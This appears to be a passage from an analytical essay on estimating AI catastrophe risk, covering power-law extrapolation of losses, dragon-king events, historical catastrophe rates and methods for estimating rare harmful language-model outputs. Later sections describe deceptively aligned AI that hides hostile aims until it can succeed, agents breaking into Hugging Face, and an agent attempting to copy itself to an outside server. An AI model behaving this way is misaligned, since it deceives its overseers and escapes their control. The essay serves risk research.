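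Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity against persistence. They used economic impact as a proxy for both, so the graph can't show whether severe events also tend to be persistent. That relationship matters because the maximum damage from a severe event is much lower if people can stop it. They don't estimate how likely any scenario is, although they argue that society will probably face a threat of losing control of AI eventually. Even if developers learned to give AI systems the right goals, ordinary malfunctions could still create such a threat once the systems had enough access.

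The ceiling on losses from a fraud is fairly low, partly because institutions outside the company contain the damage. An AI catastrophe could harm those institutions directly by disabling payment systems, electricity or government computers. It could also harm them through financial markets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the leading AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the US stock market's returns since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Even an insurer that had never sold a policy covering AI would lose money on its investments if those companies collapsed.

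A simple formula shows why this affects the ceiling. Suppose that every dollar of loss leads to r dollars of further loss, because insurers withdraw, lenders stop lending or customers stay away. A direct loss of D then grows to a total of

D / (1 − r).

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* values the lives and property destroyed in the September 11 attacks at $56 billion in today's money. The attacks cost about $150 billion in all, which implies an r of about 0.63. Insurers stopped covering terrorism, which grounded aircraft and halted building projects until the government stepped in.

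The same study suggests, as a rough worst case, that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. A total of $3 trillion would imply an r of about 0.97. Raising r from 0.97 to just 0.98 would add about $1.7 trillion. If r reached 1, the formula would give no finite total, and the loss would grow until something else stopped it. Central banks and governments keep r down, so an event that weakened them would raise both the direct damage and r. These values of r are illustrations.

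Even $100 trillion, about a year of world output, may be too low a ceiling. A catastrophe that permanently reduced world output by 10% would cost about $10 trillion every year, which adds up to about $333 trillion when discounted at 3% a year. The loss from human extinction has no market value, so the ceiling depends on how much we value humanity's survival, as it did in Weitzman's argument about climate change.

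The choice of ceiling matters more when the other limits are weaker. Raising it from $100 trillion to $333 trillion increases the expected loss by about half if the tail index is 0.65. The same change more than triples the expected loss if harm doubles every hour and it takes three days to catch half of the cases.

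## Whether small AI incidents can predict a catastrophe

AI misbehavior will probably cause many small losses before it causes a catastrophe, if it ever does. An analyst could fit a curve to those losses and extend it to sizes nobody has seen, as Henderson and colleagues did for cyber losses.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI misbehavior causes 1,000 losses above $1 million every year and that their sizes follow a power law. A loss of $100 billion is 100,000 times the starting size, so the expected number of losses above it each year is

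1,000 × (1/100,000)^α.

| Tail index α | Losses above $100 million per year | Losses above $100 billion per year | Average wait for a loss above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 50 | 0.56 | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.00003 | 32,000 years |

All three rows start from the same 1,000 incidents, yet the first gives about 18,000 times as many losses above $100 billion as the last. Doubling the number of incidents would only double each estimate. The estimates depend mostly on the tail index, which nobody has measured for AI.

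The calculation has four premises:

- the incidents come from one distribution
- the analyst knows its tail index
- the process that causes incidents stays stable
- a catastrophe lies on the same curve as the incidents

### One stable distribution with a known index

AI incidents include errors, misuse and misbehavior. As with fraud, losses from such a mixture can resemble a power law without following one at larger sizes. A counterargument is that a mixed record can still help predict larger losses if the same mixture causes them, and that analysts can check whether it does.

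Henderson and colleagues assumed that small and large cyber events share one distribution, and their checks had mixed results. They estimated one MOVEit-sized event every four years, which matched their data of one in five years. They also estimated one event ten times as large every 28 years, which seems too few. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the list of 24 past cyber catastrophes has nine events of that size between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of those losses came early, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as large as the CrowdStrike outage, which cost more than MOVEit.

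A forecast for events ten times larger than any in the data could be about right or too low by a factor of nine, depending on the period and the benchmark. In the AI example with an index of 1, the largest loss in a typical year would be around $1 billion, so a $100 billion loss would be a hundred times larger.

The index is uncertain even for risks with much longer records. Chen and Wang report values from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. In the AI example, an index of 0.6 would mean one loss above $100 billion every year, while an index of 1.5 would mean one every 32,000 years.

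Better data would narrow the range. If the true index is 1 and the analyst has 1,000 independent losses, the Hill estimate will usually fall between 0.94 and 1.06. The forecast would then be between 0.005 and 0.02 losses per year above $100 billion, which is precise enough to be useful. With 50 losses, it would range from 0.0004 to 0.24. These ranges assume that the losses follow a power law.

The chance of going five years without a loss above $100 billion is only 6% if the index is 0.65, but 95% if it is 1. Five years without such a loss would therefore be evidence against the heaviest tail, but would hardly help to choose between the other two.

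The process that generates losses can change, as it did in nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 and compares those that cost more than $20 million before and after 1980. The median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail went from roughly exponential to a much heavier power law with an index of about 0.55. An analyst who extended the earlier curve would have concluded that a loss as large as that from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, about $170 billion, was practically impossible.

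Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the nuclear industry responded to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 by improving safety and reporting more small events. Both changes could lower the median loss, but more reporting of small events would not explain why extreme losses became more common. They note that better safety controls in complex systems often suppress small accidents but lead to occasional extreme ones. If AI developers also become better at preventing small failures, a fall in the typical loss would be weak evidence about the size of the largest losses.

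Wheatley and colleagues nevertheless defend the use of past accidents. They argue that people and companies always learn from their losses, yet insurers still find stable patterns. Nuclear losses in the 1980s had much the same distribution as those from 1990 to 2014. But the nuclear industry kept similar reactors running for decades, while AI developers replace their models every few months. An analyst could use only the most recent incidents, but the forecast would be less precise. With 250 losses from one quarter instead of 1,000 from a year, the forecast in the example could be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction instead of two.

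### Dragon kings

Even a well-measured, stable curve would not help predict catastrophes if they have a different cause from small incidents. Didier Sornette, who worked on the nuclear study, uses the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that does not belong to the same distribution as smaller ones. A dragon king can occur when an accident passes some threshold and one failure starts to cause the next, so that people can no longer control it.

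The best evidence in the nuclear data comes from the amount of radiation released. Wheatley and colleagues measured it on a scale where each additional point means ten times as much radiation. Releases between 2 and 5 points follow a power law. The four largest, at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, all fall between 7 and 8.

The gap below these four releases matters as much as their size. The researchers fitted a curve to the 15 releases above 3.5 points, counting the four largest only as "bigger than the rest" so that their exact sizes would not affect the fit. It implies about four releases between 5 and 7 points and about one above 7, but there were none between 5 and 7 and four above 7.

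A model with a separate group for the largest releases fitted better than a single curve (p = 0.04). With only 15 releases, this is modest evidence, especially since the researchers chose the model after noticing the cluster.

The evidence is weaker for dollar losses. The typical p-value for the three costliest accidents since 1980 was about 0.1, and the largest losses still roughly follow a power law. Three Mile Island released a great deal of radiation on this scale but cost far less than Fukushima, so accidents that form a separate group by one measure of severity may not do so by another. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes more firmly, from outliers in both measures, that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings.

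An event can also be far larger than any other without having a separate cause. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, note that the September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest terrorist event. In a power law, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the size of the second largest is

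r^(−α).

If losses follow a power law, the chance that the largest is at least six times the second largest is 31% with a tail index of 0.65, 17% with an index of 1 and 7% with an index of 1.5. A single outlier is therefore poor evidence of a dragon king, an event too large to come from the same distribution as the rest. A cluster of outliers above an empty range is better evidence.

### An AI system that waits

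Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies this idea to AI in a simple mathematical model. Some property of a system, such as its computing power or autonomy, varies at random. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss until that property crosses a threshold, when the system jumps to a different state and the loss can be very large. In this model, an analyst who observes the system only below the threshold learns nothing about the size of the losses above it. Perrier has no data showing that real AI systems have such a threshold, and the model's heavy tail depends on further assumptions about how large the jump can be.

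A capable AI system with hostile aims might behave well for as long as it expects people to stop it, and act on those aims only when it expects to succeed. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in 2024 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, calls a system "deceptively aligned" if it is malign but pretends to be benign. The paper gives the example of an engineering assistant that never suggests building a doomsday device during training but looks for chances to do so afterwards.

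In the growth model, every large fraud was once a small one. An AI system that waited to act on harmful aims until it could cause a catastrophe would skip the intermediate sizes, which would remove this connection between small and large losses. Its record would contain the same ordinary errors as a harmless system's, so counting them would reveal little about its aims.

The main reply is that failures of intermediate size should come first, because AI systems vary in ability and some will act too early or misjudge their chances. How much warning this gives depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, there is a 90% chance that at least one fails before the first success, and on average nine will. If systems wait until they have a 90% chance, and judge it correctly, there is only a 10% chance that a failure comes first.

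Experience so far supports the reply for current systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait until they could avoid detection, and the harm was limited. But this is evidence only about systems that act early. Developers also train models not to repeat known failures. The Alignment Research Center warns that a sufficiently advanced system might keep deceiving its developers through extensive training of this kind, in which case fewer visible failures would not mean less danger.

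A failed attempt might also cost almost nothing. If an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall stops it, a database of dollar losses would either omit the case or list it among the smallest losses. To get the warning described in the reply, people would have to record what the agent was trying to do as well as what the incident cost.

### What a separate risk adds

Suppose we add to the earlier example a 0.1% chance each year of a $100 trillion loss from a cause unrelated to the ordinary incidents. This raises the expected annual loss by $100 billion. The table assumes that ordinary losses also have a ceiling of $100 trillion.

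| Tail index of ordinary incidents | Expected loss per year from the curve | Expected loss per year including the separate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | $1.17 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| 1 | $18 billion | $118 billion |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | $103 billion |

With an index of 0.65, the curve already gives so much weight to enormous losses that the separate risk adds less than a tenth. With an index of 1.5, the separate risk makes up about 97% of the total. Evidence that ordinary AI losses have a thin tail would therefore be reassuring about those losses, but it would not settle whether AI is dangerous.

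The 0.1% figure is an assumption, and incident data could hardly test it. Even if it is correct, there is a 99% chance that ten years would pass without such a loss. Anyone arguing for a higher or lower figure has to rely on other evidence, such as what AI systems can do, what they try to do in tests and how well people could stop them.

### Historical catastrophes as a check

Past catastrophes provide a check that does not depend on fraud data. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, counted events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% per year. All of them were epidemics, wars or famines.

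Steinhardt gives a rate of 0.2% per year for events that kill at least 10% of people. This figure comes from a curve rather than a direct count. Among events that killed at least 1%, he found that frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, which corresponds to a tail index of 1.

The curve does not fit smaller events. It implies that events killing at least 0.1% of the population should occur at a rate of 20% per year, but the recorded rate is 8%. An analyst who had only the rates for the 0.1% and 1% thresholds would infer an index of about 0.6 and estimate a rate of 0.5% per year for events that kill at least 10%, two and a half times Steinhardt's figure. He suggests that the true distribution may be lognormal, or that records of the smaller events may be incomplete. In either case, extrapolating from the small events would have overestimated the rate of large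 ones.

To compare these rates with the AI example, we have to put a dollar value on deaths. Wheatley and colleagues used $6 million per death, the lowest of several figures from US agencies. At that value, the deaths of 1% of today's population would be a loss of about $500 trillion. If we remove the ceiling and extend the curves that far, an index of 0.65 gives a 0.2% chance per year of such a loss, which is a tenth of the historical rate from all causes. An index of 1 gives 0.0002%. The historical record is therefore compatible with all three tails, even the heaviest, and we can't use it to determine which is right.

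The record also cannot include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. Since none of the 11 events came from a new technology, it is debatable whether they belong in the same reference class as AI. Steinhardt thinks this history should make us less worried about any given technology, but he also argues that AI shares important features with the causes of past catastrophes, since it can copy itself like a disease and coordinate like an army.

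He estimates a 5% chance that historical causes will produce a catastrophe that kills 10% of people in the next 25 years, and he expects AI to add another 10 percentage points. He based the second figure on his own judgment about how AI could cause harm, not on the sizes of past AI incidents. His AI estimate is about 0.4% per year, four times the separate risk assumed above, though for a much worse outcome.

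### How often a model misbehaves and how much harm follows

Some AI researchers use "tail risk" to mean the probability that a model does something very bad, without measuring how bad. The Alignment Research Center defines it as

P(C(M(x)) = 1),

where x is an input drawn at random from some set, M(x) is what the model does with it, and C is a detector that gives 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. This is a frequency. A disaster that costs $1 billion and one that costs $100 trillion both count as 1.

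The frequencies of interest are too low to measure by trial and error, so the center proposed looking inside the model. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is 1 in 10^40, which no test could measure directly. The estimate depends heavily on independence, because the probability would be 1 in 100 if the features were always active together.

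Another method, importance sampling, has worked better so far. Researchers make the bad outcome more common and then correct for the change. For example, if they alter a model so that a harmful answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, they count each occurrence as one thousandth. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling on small language models with extrapolation from the models' internal activity. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

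In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to extrapolating losses. They measured the probability that each test query would produce a particular bad response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then transformed the ten highest probabilities, fitted a line to them, and extended it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. In this method, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

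For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the bad response one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, so its magnitude has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will produce the response about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60.

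Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The extrapolation worked well, but conditions were favorable. The model did not change, the test queries came from the same source as the later ones, and the researchers could check each forecast by running more queries. None of these conditions would hold for a forecast of AI catastrophe. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people start asking different kinds of questions, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

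*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a question, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it gave only its most likely response. After 10,000 random responses to each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. Importance sampling produced similar probability estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

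These methods are still developing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tries to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reports that models' internal activity is also heavy-tailed, and that methods that ignore this mostly overestimate the probability of rare events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from physics for the same purpose. It notes that behavior nobody saw during development may become prominent once millions of people use a model.

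*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring severity, because it estimates the chance that a response exceeds each of several thresholds. It estimates the probability of rare responses in steps. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, four steps reach a probability of 1 in 10,000. The study tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it defines severity as how long or repetitive a response is, and a response ten times as long wastes more computing power without causing ten times as much harm.

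Expected harm depends on what happens after a model misbehaves, as well as how often it does. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day and takes a harmful action in response to one in a million of them. If each of those 1,000 actions costs $100, the total is $100,000 a day. But if one in a million of the harmful actions also leads to a $100 billion loss, the expected loss rises by $100 million a day. Even a perfect estimate of how often the model misbehaves would miss nearly all of the expected harm, which depends on what the model has access to and whether anyone can stop it.

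Estimates of frequency could still help with an AI system that waits for a real opportunity to cause harm. The Alignment Research Center argues that even a very good deceiver would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, perhaps once in a trillion times. A harmless system would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. Researchers would therefore need an estimate only precise enough to distinguish a deceptive system from a harmless one. But they would also need a detector that recognizes nearly every kind of catastrophe and almost never raises a false alarm, and the center says it does not yet know how to build one.
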